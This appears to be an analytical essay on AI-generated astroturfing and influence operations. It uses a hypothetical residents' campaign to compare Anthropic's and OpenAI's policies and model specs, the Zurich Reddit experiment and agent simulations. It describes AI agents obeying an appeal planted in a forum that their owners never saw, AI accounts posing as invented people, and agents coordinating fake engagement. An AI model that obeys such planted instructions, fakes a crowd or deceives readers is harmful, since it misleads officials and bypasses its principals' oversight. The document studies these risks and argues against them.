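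The concern was real, whoever these accounts belonged to. OpenAI calls the debate legitimate and found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) reports that independent researchers consider the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference thin. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has a stake in the outcome. Its evidence may well be sound, but it would be a mistake to treat a resident as part of a foreign campaign because she complains about her bill. The clinic's supporters would also risk being mistaken for part of a fake campaign if a stranger added fake accounts to their side.

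OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a case where a refusal changed little. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

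The user's reports described a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese government, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. According to one report, the operators filed thousands of complaints about a dissident's posts on X until the platform restricted his account. OpenAI confirmed that the account was restricted but did not confirm why.

### Why most operations reached few people

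Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to 6.

| Operation | What it ran | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 tweets | 1 |
| French agency | About 70 news sites and more than 320 X accounts | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 X accounts and a news site | 2 |
| Rybar, a Russian network | Posts on X and Telegram in several languages | 3 |
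| Campaign for an alleged cult leader in Argentina | False news pages on Facebook, with comments | Low 4 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily material for an FM radio station | 4 |

Early disruption is one possible explanation for the low ratings. Developers can see a campaign while its operators are still planning it, and Anthropic says it stopped the French agency before the sites could build an audience. Platforms also removed almost 200 accounts in the first few days of the campaign against Takaichi, by the operators' own count.

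But the French agency had already published nearly 9,000 articles, and most drew little visible response. That looks more like a failure to find readers than a campaign cut short. In Argentina, the operators mostly commented on articles they had written themselves, and a typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions. The operation got its rating because regional news sites ran some of its articles.

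One batch of tweets from the Rybar network helps separate the effect of the writing from the effect of distribution. A user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most successful got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827. Six tweets are a small sample, and the texts differed, but OpenAI reasonably concludes that an account's existing audience probably mattered more than the AI writing. The radio station also supports this conclusion, because it had listeners before Claude wrote anything for it.

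Older evidence also suggests weak effects. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Russian accounts that tried to influence the 2016 US election on Twitter. 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, even though the operators had plenty of time.

None of this settles how effective an undisturbed AI campaign would be. The published cases include only campaigns that companies caught. Anthropic can't directly track an operation's content after it leaves Claude, so it has to rely on public posts and other companies' data. The best test would be to leave some campaigns running and compare them with the ones that companies shut down, but no company is likely to do that deliberately.

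The low ratings are also a poor guide for a town of a few thousand people. A new website or X account has to attract readers, but the town forum already has them, and the health board will open a letter from a stranger with no followers. An operation that would score 1 on the Breakout Scale could still supply most of the letters the board receives about the clinic.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

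Researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments to an audience that was ready to listen. On r/changemyview, a Reddit community, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Anyone whose view shifts awards the commenter a "delta", so deltas provide a record of persuasion. For about four months from November 2024, the researchers used accounts there to post more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them.

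The researchers wanted to find out how persuasive AI could be outside a laboratory, so that platforms and the public could prepare for its misuse. They compared three kinds of reply. One responded only to the post. Another used a second model's guesses about the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's earlier posts. The third imitated comments that had won deltas. The researchers said that one of them checked every comment before it went up, so these were not fully autonomous agents.

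The researchers claimed, in a draft they never formally published, that their AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human comments. That is a large effect, but the human comments came from the community's ordinary traffic, not from a matched group writing under the same conditions. Some of the AI accounts also invented personal histories. One posed as a rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. We therefore can't tell how much of the effect came from good arguments and how much from false testimony, which may persuade people whether or not an AI wrote it.

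The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and told the community in April 2025. Their rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. They complained to the university that the researchers had experimented on members without consent, and asked it to block publication. Many members were angry to learn that the people they had confided in did not exist.

The university's ethics commission had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the complaint, it issued a formal warning to the lead researcher. At first it also told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. As criticism grew, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief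 lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced formal legal demands.

### Groups of agents in simulations

Investigators who uncover a campaign can seldom tell how much direction its agents needed. Researchers can vary the amount of direction in a simulation, but they have to use more agents in place of the public.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small imitation of X with 50 agents. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the candidate. The researchers ran three versions of the simulation, three times each. In the first, the ten campaigners knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met regularly to review their results and agree on tactics.

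| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' reposts that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Density of links within the team (maximum 1) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Reposts by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

The campaigners supported each other about as closely when they only knew who their teammates were as when they planned together. Planning still helped the hashtag spread, but comments from ordinary agents hardly changed, and the campaigners didn't reach a more varied audience.

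The researchers told these agents to run a campaign, and the agents worked out the method themselves. Their posts had an average similarity of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary agents, and they were roughly three times as likely to repost the same things, so a detector of the usual kind might well have caught them. The agents that Schroeder and colleagues fear would have to work together without posting such similar content.

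*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) tested whether an argument is more persuasive when it comes from several accounts. In each trial, 12 agents with different personalities discussed a question of platform policy for six rounds and voted on one another's posts. In two of the four set-ups, a campaign also pushed one side, posting from either one account or four. Either way, every agent saw exactly one campaign post in every round after the first. The researchers ran 448 trials with seven fairly small models.

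Four accounts had no reliable advantage over one. On a scale from −3 to +3, they shifted opinion by 0.06 more than a single account did among the main group of models and by 0.04 less among the larger ones. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The finding is useful because the researchers held exposure constant, whereas studies of real campaigns can't easily separate the effect of more accounts from the effect of people seeing the message more often.

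In practice, an operator opens more accounts largely to get more exposure. No agent in the experiment saw two campaign posts side by side, but a reader of the town forum might see what looks like thirty residents agreeing in one thread. The vote experiments with real users are better evidence of how people respond to signs of popularity.

In Usman and Williamson's clearest result, which involved no campaign, agents that read a feed of one another's most popular posts ended up using slightly more similar words than agents that saw only the topic. If the same happens with personal assistants, fifty people who each ask their own agent to comment on the clinic may produce similar posts without coordinating. Detectors that rely on similar text would then raise more false alarms.

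### Agents that recruit other agents

Operators set up the agents in all the real campaigns described above. None of those cases involved an agent persuading someone else's agent to join, as in the clinic secretary's request (h).

Something similar happened in Orlando and colleagues' simulation, where the ordinary users were also agents. More than 80% of the sympathetic users that adopted the campaign's hashtag did so after seeing ten or fewer campaign posts. But these agents were playing members of the public and had no owner whose wishes they were supposed to follow.

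The best-known case outside a laboratory comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, a user reported that his agent had founded a mock religion called Crustafarianism overnight, built a website for it and signed up dozens of other agents as "prophets". It is unclear how much of this the agents did on their own, because owners could tell their agents what to post, and the security firm Wiz found that people could post while pretending to be agents. Wiz also found that only about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, so the number of agents greatly overstated how many people were involved.

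A joke religion does its members no harm, but an appeal to write to the health board could spread in the same way. If fifty residents each had an agent with access to their email, and all fifty agents acted on an invitation their owners never saw, the board would receive fifty letters from real residents' addresses. A check for fake accounts would find none, even though no resident had decided to write.

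## What do AI developers tell their models and users?

How an agent responds to an appeal like the one in request (h) depends largely on how its developer trained it. Developers publish two kinds of document about such behaviour: usage policies, which customers must follow or risk suspension, and model specifications, which developers train their models to follow.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually no more than three months ahead of how current models behave. Models sometimes fall short of it. OpenAI measured 87% overall compliance for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its earlier models.

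If the clinic secretary tells an assistant that fifty members will sign and send the letters it writes, then posts them through fifty logins, she has broken the usage policy. The assistant may still have followed its specification, because it responded reasonably to what she told it. OpenAI accepts that a model can rely only on what it observes in the conversation, and rarely knows the user's full intentions or what happens to the text afterwards.

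### Anthropic's ban on deceptive campaigns

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version in force since 12 November 2026, has a section on deceptive campaigns and artificial activity. The section's first rule forbids customers from creating fake personas, accounts, media outlets or organisations, or impersonating real ones, to mislead people. The deception can be about where the content comes from, "how widely a view is held", or whether a human is speaking. Anthropic's examples include sock puppets, astroturfing and fake reviews.

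Because the rule refers to how widely a view is held, fifty letters about the clinic would break it if the secretary had invented the signers, even if the letters were accurate.

A second rule forbids hiding who sponsors messages meant to influence the public or officials. The broadband industry's 2017 net neutrality campaign would have broken this rule even if every commenter had been real, because its organisers concealed the industry's role. Anthropic also forbids spreading content through supposedly independent websites or accounts to hide their common source, which covers the French agency's 70 news sites. Another rule covers attempts to influence search engines and AI systems by planting content that misrepresents its origin.

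Customers also may not build or maintain tools designed for deceptive campaigns, or sell such campaigns as a service. This rule would cover the Malaysian election platform, where much of Claude's work was software that looked ordinary. The rule is harder to apply to a program that rewrites one letter in fifty voices, because it could be used by either a group of fifty people or one person with fifty accounts.

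Anthropic's section on democratic processes also bars customers from having Claude produce calls or messages "at scale" for voters or officials while hiding that a machine made them. Anthropic doesn't define "at scale". Unlike the rule on fake personas, this rule concerns the machine's role rather than the number of supporters, so it could affect an honest campaign. If a group's secretary has an agent send fifty letters that fifty real members approved, and none of the letters mentions AI, someone could argue that the secretary has broken the rule. The argument is much weaker if each member reads, edits and sends a letter personally, because those messages are hardly automated.

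Anthropic also forbids behaviour that circumvents "the guardrails or terms of other platforms", which brings at least some of those platforms' rules into Anthropic's policy. X, for example, prohibits automated likes, so a user who has Claude like even one post might break Anthropic's rules as well as X's. But "circumvent" could also mean something narrower, such as getting around a technical barrier, and it's unclear from the policy which meaning applies.

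Anthropic holds customers responsible for what their agents do through browsers and other tools. Agents that communicate directly with outside users must disclose that they are AI. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors for violations and can warn customers, slow their access or close their accounts. Automatic safeguards may also block a response, but Anthropic notes that a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule.

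The policy lets Anthropic agree on different restrictions with some government customers if it judges that the contract and other safeguards are enough to limit the harm. Governments run some of the largest influence operations, so the value of this condition depends on how strictly Anthropic applies it.

### What Anthropic forbids agents to do

Anthropic's separate help page, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, gives more concrete examples. In April 2026, it told customers not to use agents to create artificial engagement through likes or comments, or to manipulate online polls and voting systems. It also prohibited managing multiple accounts to evade detection, coordinating harassment across accounts, and spamming government services.

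These examples cover most of requests (e) to (g) more directly than the general policy does. The secretary's fifty likes from fifty logins are artificial engagement, and votes cast the same way would manipulate the forum's voting system.

The page also forbids agents to "bulk report" people or content through abuse reporting systems. Unlike Meta's definition of mass reporting, this example isn't limited to wrongful reports, so a Claude agent that filed fifty accurate reports about the blogger's comments might still break Anthropic's rule. Moderators could struggle to handle even accurate reports if agents sent too many.

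### From a ban on lobbying to a ban on deception

Until September 2025, Anthropic broadly prohibited all lobbying and campaign content. Read strictly, this ban would have stopped the secretary from using Claude even for request (a), a single letter in her own name. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the company had been cautious because nobody knew how AI-written material would affect democracy. Users told the company that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing.

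Anthropic replaced the ban with narrower restrictions on uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes, or targeted voters and campaigns. The help page on agents dates from the same update.

The 2025 policy treated artificial movements as a political problem and covered them alongside its rules on elections. In the November 2026 version, the section on deceptive campaigns applies to any subject, so it forbids fake enthusiasm for a diet pill as clearly as fake enthusiasm for a candidate. By contrast, the 2026 section on democratic processes no longer includes voter targeting as such, although other parts of the policy still limit the profiling of individuals.

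These changes mostly help the clinic's supporters, who can now ask for openly partisan letters as long as they are honest about who is writing. But the changes also make Anthropic's rules harder to enforce automatically, because a filter can detect that a letter asks an official to vote against something but can't determine from the letter whether the person who signed it exists.

### What the constitution adds

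Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, has reviewed several versions of OpenAI's Model Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution with OpenAI's greater reliance on rules of action.

Three passages in the constitution are relevant to amplification. The first covers requests from people Claude can't identify. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message, then choose the response that would be best across the whole group. Claude should refuse a sufficiently dangerous request even if almost every sender is harmless. It can help even when many senders have bad motives if the possible harm is small and the benefit is large.

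In an invented example, 100 people each ask Claude for fifty letters to a local board, all in different voices. Eighty are organisers with willing members, and twenty are operators with fifty accounts each. Refusing everyone would fail eighty honest groups to stop twenty fake ones, while writing every letter without question could help put 1,000 false letters in front of officials. The choice depends on the mix of senders, the harm each fake campaign does and whether a follow-up question would separate the two groups. Nobody has published good figures for any of these.

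The same exercise gives a clearer answer for request (a), which asks for one letter. Nearly everyone who sends it probably wants to write to the board, so Claude should help. But the exercise does not protect against an operator who spreads a campaign over fifty separate chats.

The second passage concerns people's independent thinking. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid manipulation and help people reason for themselves, because Claude talks to so many people that even a slight distortion in its influence could have a large effect on society. This weighs against faking a crowd, which other residents might take as evidence about the clinic. It doesn't weigh against writing a one-sided letter, since the constitution doesn't treat persuasive writing that a user asks for as a lie by Claude.

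The third passage is about illegitimate power. People who seize power have usually needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and ordinary employees, who could refuse. Anthropic worries that AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help.

Fifty fake letters about a small clinic are far less serious than a coup, and it would be a stretch to read this passage as a rule against them, but the mechanism is similar. Twenty public relations employees told to pose as local parents can object, resign or talk to a reporter. An operator who replaces them with one agent and fifty accounts removes that check, unless the agent refuses.

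### OpenAI's five values

OpenAI released its first Model Spec in 2024. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a version that encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions.

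OpenAI therefore reorganised the Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what the company means by each, and the last column below shows how they apply to the clinic.

| Value | OpenAI's explanation | What it could mean for the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understand what matters to people and help them pursue it | Help the secretary make her case |
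| Harm minimisation | Respect firm safety limits and consider foreseeable consequences | Consider what happens if the board believes in fifty invented residents |
| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of | An agent shouldn't hide what it has posted |
| Human agency | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act | Help members express their own views |
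| Care | Attend to those affected, follow relevant social and professional norms, and do reliable work | Take account of the blogger and other forum users |

These values can conflict, as Mowshowitz points out, and they do in the case of the secretary's fifty logins. Faithfulness to her intent favours posting the letters, while harm minimisation and care favour not writing them. The honesty value, as Newsroom America summarises it, concerns the model's truthfulness about its own knowledge and actions, so it doesn't directly settle whether the model may help a user mislead someone else.

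OpenAI doesn't want its models to resolve such conflicts by deciding what is best for the world. In its March 2026 explanation, it describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that models should pursue on their own. The model should follow the Spec and the applicable instructions even when some people would dislike the result. An assistant following this approach wouldn't decide whether the clinic deserves to survive before agreeing to draft a letter.

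### Whose instructions count

OpenAI ranks instructions in what it calls a chain of command. Its Spec of 27 October 2025 sets out the levels (OpenAI, 2025), and Mowshowitz reports that they are fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 version.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI | OpenAI's root rules |
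| Developer | The company that built the app, or a default in the Spec | Higher levels; developers can explicitly change the Spec's defaults |
| User | The person using it, or a default in the Spec | Higher levels; users can explicitly change the Spec's defaults |
| Guideline | Weaker defaults in the Spec | Users and developers, even by implication |
| No authority | Web pages, quoted text, tool results | The model ignores such instructions unless a higher level gives them authority |

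Under this scheme, a forum post that tells every AI reader to email the health board has no authority over the secretary's agent. She asked for a summary of the discussion, so the agent can report the appeal to her without obeying it. The 2026 version also lists manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk, whereas in 2025 OpenAI treated a model misled by instructions hidden in a website as one example of a misaligned goal.

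By default, OpenAI wants its model to approach questions objectively, but a user can explicitly ask it to take a side, for example in a persuasive letter. The model shouldn't assume that a user wants a one-sided answer just because they seem likely to enjoy one.

An agent must be more careful when guessing what the user would allow. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level, and that one request in a particular setting doesn't establish a lasting preference. If the secretary once let her agent post an appeal on the forum, the agent shouldn't assume she wants one posted there every day.

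### Manipulation, civic life and delegation

The Spec's red-line principles are commitments by OpenAI that apply wherever it deploys its models. In one, OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" exclusion or manipulation, for undermining human autonomy, or for eroding participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged in October 2026.

A public consultation on a clinic is a civic process, and fifty invented residents could discredit or crowd out the real ones. Still, the red line doesn't give an assistant a clear instruction. OpenAI doesn't say how many letters count as "scaled", and in the 2025 Spec the red lines appear in an overview written mainly for human readers. If the fifty members are real and find it hard to write alone, refusing to write their letters could also reduce participation.

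The 2025 versions of the Spec had a more specific rule against targeted political manipulation. It applied to content that both tried to manipulate people's political views and exploited the characteristics of a particular person or group. The Spec allowed general persuasive writing.

That rule covers a different kind of deception from the one in request (e). It could apply to an operator who sends frightening messages about clinic closures only to parents of sick children, even if she uses her real name. Another operator might write fifty calm, accurate letters under fifty invented names, which would mislead readers about the number of supporters but needn't exploit anything about the readers themselves. Anthropic's ban on misleading people about how widely a view is held fits this second case much better.

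The Spec's requirement that models obey the law doesn't fill the gap either, because many fake campaigns are legal and a model that checked only for illegality would often have no reason to refuse. The root rules mostly forbid conduct such as breaking laws or contributing to catastrophic harm, and Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 version places more emphasis on legal violations and the exposure of private information.

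According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now tells the model not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. If an agent may not post as fifty invented residents, it shouldn't write a script to do it, hand the job to a second agent or hire a freelancer. This instruction applies less clearly when the agent gives its text to the secretary and she decides to post it herself, because the user has then acted. That still leaves the earlier question of whether the model should have written the text.

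OpenAI also expanded its guidance on side effects, the changes an action causes beyond what the user asked for. The 2025 Spec gives sending an email as an example of an action that may be difficult or impossible to reverse. OpenAI asks models to keep actions proportionate, avoid bad surprises and prefer steps that someone can undo, while still completing the task. By those standards, saving fifty messages as drafts is safer than sending them.

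The new version changes this guidance from a root rule to a user-level default, which Mowshowitz regrets. He welcomes a new section on human oversight. It includes a root-level instruction that the model must treat its side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. An agent therefore can't justify flooding the town forum with posts by assuming the forum is a simulation.

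### Easy examples and hard cases

Mowshowitz thought the old Spec was solid and considers the new one similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the examples have "overdetermined answers". Because several considerations point the same way, he argues, neither the model nor the reader learns what OpenAI wants when considerations conflict.

One example that KIberblick describes is open to this criticism. An agent that pays its user's bills automatically receives one with changed bank details, and should check before paying. Fraud prevention, caution and common sense are all reasons to ask. The example would help less with letter 17, where asking might protect the health board but also annoy a busy volunteer with fifty willing members.

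The criticism is more serious because OpenAI had said in March that its examples usually involve a hard prompt near an important boundary, since they are meant to make a distinction clear. Requests (c) and (e), which can involve identical letters, would make a good pair of such examples.

Easy examples can show the tone OpenAI wants and reveal when a model fails at something basic. OpenAI keeps the number of examples small and relies on larger sets of tests for unusual cases. But OpenAI says it publishes the Spec partly to allow public debate, and the public can't easily debate a boundary that appears only in internal tests or training.

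### OpenAI's usage policies and other companies

OpenAI's usage policies have been stricter about politics than its Spec. The version adopted in October 2025 forbade deception, spam and impersonation, as well as political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had dropped its own blanket ban on campaigning and lobbying a month earlier. OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether a patient who asks ChatGPT for help with a letter to a health board is lobbying. An ordinary reader might think so, but few people would consider the letter misuse.

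Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans spam, deceptive impersonation, and passing off AI-written content as solely human work in order to deceive. These rules deal mostly with who or what produced a text, so they would apply more readily to the invented father in request (e) than to fifty real accounts that one person had paid to repeat a message.

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama, a family of models that people can download, expressly bans generating false online engagement and gives fake reviews as an example. That is close to request (f). Meta has limited means to enforce the ban, though, because someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer doesn't send their requests through Meta.

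xAI has published the standing instructions it gives its chatbot Grok since May 2025, which lets outsiders see what the company tells the model before a user types anything. Microsoft released a rulebook for its AI in September 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions.

### Fifty letters, fifty accounts and fifty likes

Applied to the clinic, the Anthropic and OpenAI documents agree most about request (e) and least about request (f).

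| Document | (c) Fifty members approve and send letters | (e) One person uses fifty accounts | (f) Added votes, likes and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy and help page | Allowed, with some doubt if an agent sends them without disclosing AI | Banned | Fake engagement banned; other platforms' terms may restrict even a genuine like |
| Claude's constitution | Depends on who plausibly asks and the possible harm | Weighs against helping | No specific rule in the passages on influence and power |
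| OpenAI's usage policies (2025) | Unclear because of the ban on lobbying | Banned as deception | Fake engagement banned as deception or spam |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Generally favours helping | Red line may apply | Depends on harm, norms and side effects |

OpenAI's guidance on assuming good intentions helps with request (c). In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first making the user justify selling tobacco. By the same reasoning, the model shouldn't make the secretary prove that the clinic is worth keeping. It can still ask whether the members will see their letters, because the answer determines whether the letters are honest.

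The members' privacy also matters. The secretary has described how some of them use the clinic, and KIberblick reports that under the new Spec, models should consider whether information suits its audience. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. The father may have told the secretary about his son's asthma without expecting it to appear in a public consultation, so getting his approval of letter 17 protects his family as well as the health board.

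Request (e) violates Anthropic's policy in several ways, including by using fake personas and hiding the content's common source. OpenAI's 2025 usage policies also prohibit it as deception. The Spec is less direct, so a model might have to reason from the red line on manipulation or from the foreseeable harm to the consultation. This assumes the assistant knows about the fifty logins.

For request (f), the companies differ on small, sincere actions. Suppose the secretary asks her agent to upvote one friendly post from her only account, and the forum forbids automated votes. The vote wouldn't mislead anyone about how many people support the clinic, but it may still break Anthropic's rule on other platforms' terms, which she can't waive. OpenAI's new guidance on social norms, by contrast, is a default. Constantin reports that users and developers can change most of the Spec's rules, with firm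 limits only where people need protection. If no firmer rule applies, the secretary could tell a GPT agent to cast the vote anyway, leaving the forum to enforce its own ban.

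## Does a good cause justify helping?

The clinic secretary has a much stronger case for some of her requests than for others. If the clinic closes, patients without cars will struggle to get care, and much of the town probably agrees with her, so she may feel that rules about how many logins she uses miss the point. A template would help more people speak, but using fifty logins would only make it look as if more people had spoken.

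### What a small group gains

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to petition officials together, and Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of association. These rights bind governments, so they don't oblige a company's assistant to draft anything, but they are a good reason to treat a request for fifty letters as normal civic activity unless something suggests otherwise. The rights belong to real people, so each of a group's fifty members has the right to petition, but its secretary doesn't gain additional rights by opening extra accounts.

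Wealthy interests already pay for this kind of help. *Grassroots for Hire*, by the sociologist Edward Walker, describes an industry of consultants whom Fortune 500 companies hire to mobilise the public against regulation or protest. Some advocacy groups hire them too, but a residents' group with eighty members probably can't afford to. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the powerful have long hired writers to make their ideas persuasive, and that it is good for AI to offer more people the same service.

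Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) set out the most developed case for helping in *Puppets or partners?*, though they end up sceptical of it. They compare coordinated posting to a trade union. One resident's post disappears among paid advertisements and influencers, but hundreds of residents who post together may get noticed. AI can also help people who hold an opinion but can't express it well, such as someone who writes English as a third language. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) similarly suggests that agencies could weigh AI-assisted public comments differently but, for fairness and accessibility, shouldn't exclude them.

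One reply is that rich groups can use the same assistants. According to *Agentic Inequality* (2025), agents could strengthen grassroots groups if access is broad, or increase the influence of elites if it isn't. A hospital chain that wants the clinic closed can buy voter data, advertising and staff as well as an AI subscription. Helping the residents write gives them something they lacked, but it may not reduce the chain's advantage.

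Refusing to help could widen the gap, though. A lobby with a press office loses little when an assistant declines to write fifty letters, but the secretary may have nobody else to ask. This is a strong argument for helping with request (c), in which fifty members send their own letters. It barely supports helping with request (e), because the secretary is the only person speaking through the fifty logins and could already write to the board.

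Her opponents may be using the same tools. SEJ noted that officials have received apparently fake messages against renewable energy. Javaid (2026) reports in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that US campaigns now text voters through bots designed to sound like the candidate. Kunst and colleagues expect an arms race in which each faction adopts such methods for fear of losing to the others.

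If the other side is faking letters, the secretary has a real grievance. But if she fakes letters too, the board won't be able to trust either side's. She would do better to ask the board to telephone a sample of the senders on both sides. She might also be wrong about her opponents, and they could use the same suspicion to excuse faking letters themselves.

### True sentences from people who don't exist

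The fifty letters can deceive the board even if every sentence in them is accurate. A letter's contents might show that the last bus leaves too early, but its existence also suggests that a resident cared enough to write. In *Liars and Trolls and Bots Online*, Harris (2023) makes this argument about invented people on social media, who can share only accurate material and still give a false picture of what the public thinks of it.

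Paterson (2024), in *Sock Puppetry in Online Communication*, identifies the problem as misleading readers about who is taking part. Her oldest example is Alexander Hamilton, a founder of the United States, who published political essays as "Camillus" and then praised them in the same newspaper as "Philo Camillus". Hamilton may well have believed everything Philo Camillus wrote, but he still misled readers into thinking that someone else had praised the essays.

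The ancient Greek idea of *parrhesia*, or speaking freely, separates these duties. Gilewicz and Allard-Huver explain in *Digital Parrhesia as a Counterweight to Astroturfing* (2014) that it requires speakers to tell the truth, sincerely believe it and represent themselves honestly. The secretary meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because she speaks through invented residents. In *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (2026), Alloing, Fournier and colleagues likewise treat an organisation's sincerity and the authenticity of its public as separate questions. The secretary's sincere belief in a good cause doesn't make her fifty invented residents authentic.

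She doesn't know whether most of the town supports the clinic, and people who feel strongly about a cause often overestimate how many others agree. This weakens the argument that her fake letters only make a real majority visible, though that argument is still better than "the letters are true". If she is right about the majority, she can collect signatures. If most residents support the clinic but can't be bothered to sign anything, the board should know that too.

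She could also point out that most fake campaigns seem to achieve little. Pham, Rubel and Castro argue in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy* that the wrong in organised political manipulation can't be reduced to its effects on individuals. But even someone who judges actions only by their results should find the secretary's defence odd, because the fakes can save the clinic only if they influence the board, and in that case they aren't harmless.

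### What 500 letters tell the board

False letters also make real ones weaker evidence for the board. Suppose, for illustration, that the board starts out thinking wide and narrow support for the clinic are equally likely, and that the probability of 500 letters arriving is 0.8 if support is wide and 0.1 if it is narrow. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the letters favour one explanation over the other, is 0.8/0.1 = 8. If the letters arrive, the even odds become 8 to 1, so the board should be about 89% confident that support is wide.

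Now suppose there is a 50% chance that someone could and would generate 500 letters regardless of support. The probability that the letters arrive is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90 if support is wide and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it is narrow. The ratio of the two falls to about 1.6, so receiving the letters raises a 50% estimate that support is wide to only 62%.

| Chance that someone generates the letters regardless | Probability of 500 letters if support is wide | Probability if support is narrow | Likelihood ratio | Board's confidence in wide support |
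|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 89% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.19 | 4.3 | 81% |
| 25% | 0.85 | 0.33 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 50% |

A 10% chance of faking nearly halves the ratio. Honest campaigns become less credible too. If 500 real residents write to the board when the chance of faking is 50%, the board should be only 62% confident.

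Fakers gain most when faking is rare, because the board still trusts its mail. At a faking rate of 10%, an invented campaign would raise the board's confidence to 81%. Each new fake campaign reduces that trust, yet organisers on every side can believe that their own cause justifies another.

The same example also shows why an honest group might feel pressure to cheat. If the 500 letters don't arrive, the board's confidence drops to 18% whether the chance of faking is zero or 50%, because a group willing to fake letters would have sent them. Faking therefore makes real letters less persuasive without making it any safer to send none.

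*Astroturf* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) uses a formal model to show why the cost of lobbying matters. An official wants a policy that matches the size of a problem. An interest group knows the size but always wants a stricter policy than the official does. If lobbying is free and the group's bias is large enough, the group will report a big problem every time, so the official learns nothing from the report.

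A cost can make the group believable. Suppose a small problem calls for a policy of 0 and a large one for a policy of 10, and the group always wants a policy 6 higher than the problem calls for. Its loss is the square of the distance between the policy it gets and the one it wants.

- If the problem is small, the group wants 6. Persuading the official to choose 10 instead of 0 cuts its loss from 36 to 16, a gain of 20.
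- If the problem is large, the group wants 16. The same change cuts its loss from 256 to 36, a gain of 220.

If lobbying costs more than 20 but less than 220, the group will lobby only when the problem is large, so the official can believe the group when it does. In Lyon and Maxwell's account of astroturfing, a company secretly pays a like-minded group to lobby when the group normally wouldn't, so its lobbying is no longer reliable evidence that the problem is large.

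AI could weaken the link between letters and public support without any secrecy, just by making letters easier to write, which complicates the case for helping. Suppose nobody fakes anything, but assistants make writing so easy that 500 real letters arrive with a probability of 0.95 if support is wide and 0.3 if it is narrow. The ratio of those probabilities is about 3.2, and the board's confidence that support is wide is 76%, down from 89%. The board hears from more people but learns less from each letter about how much its writer cares.

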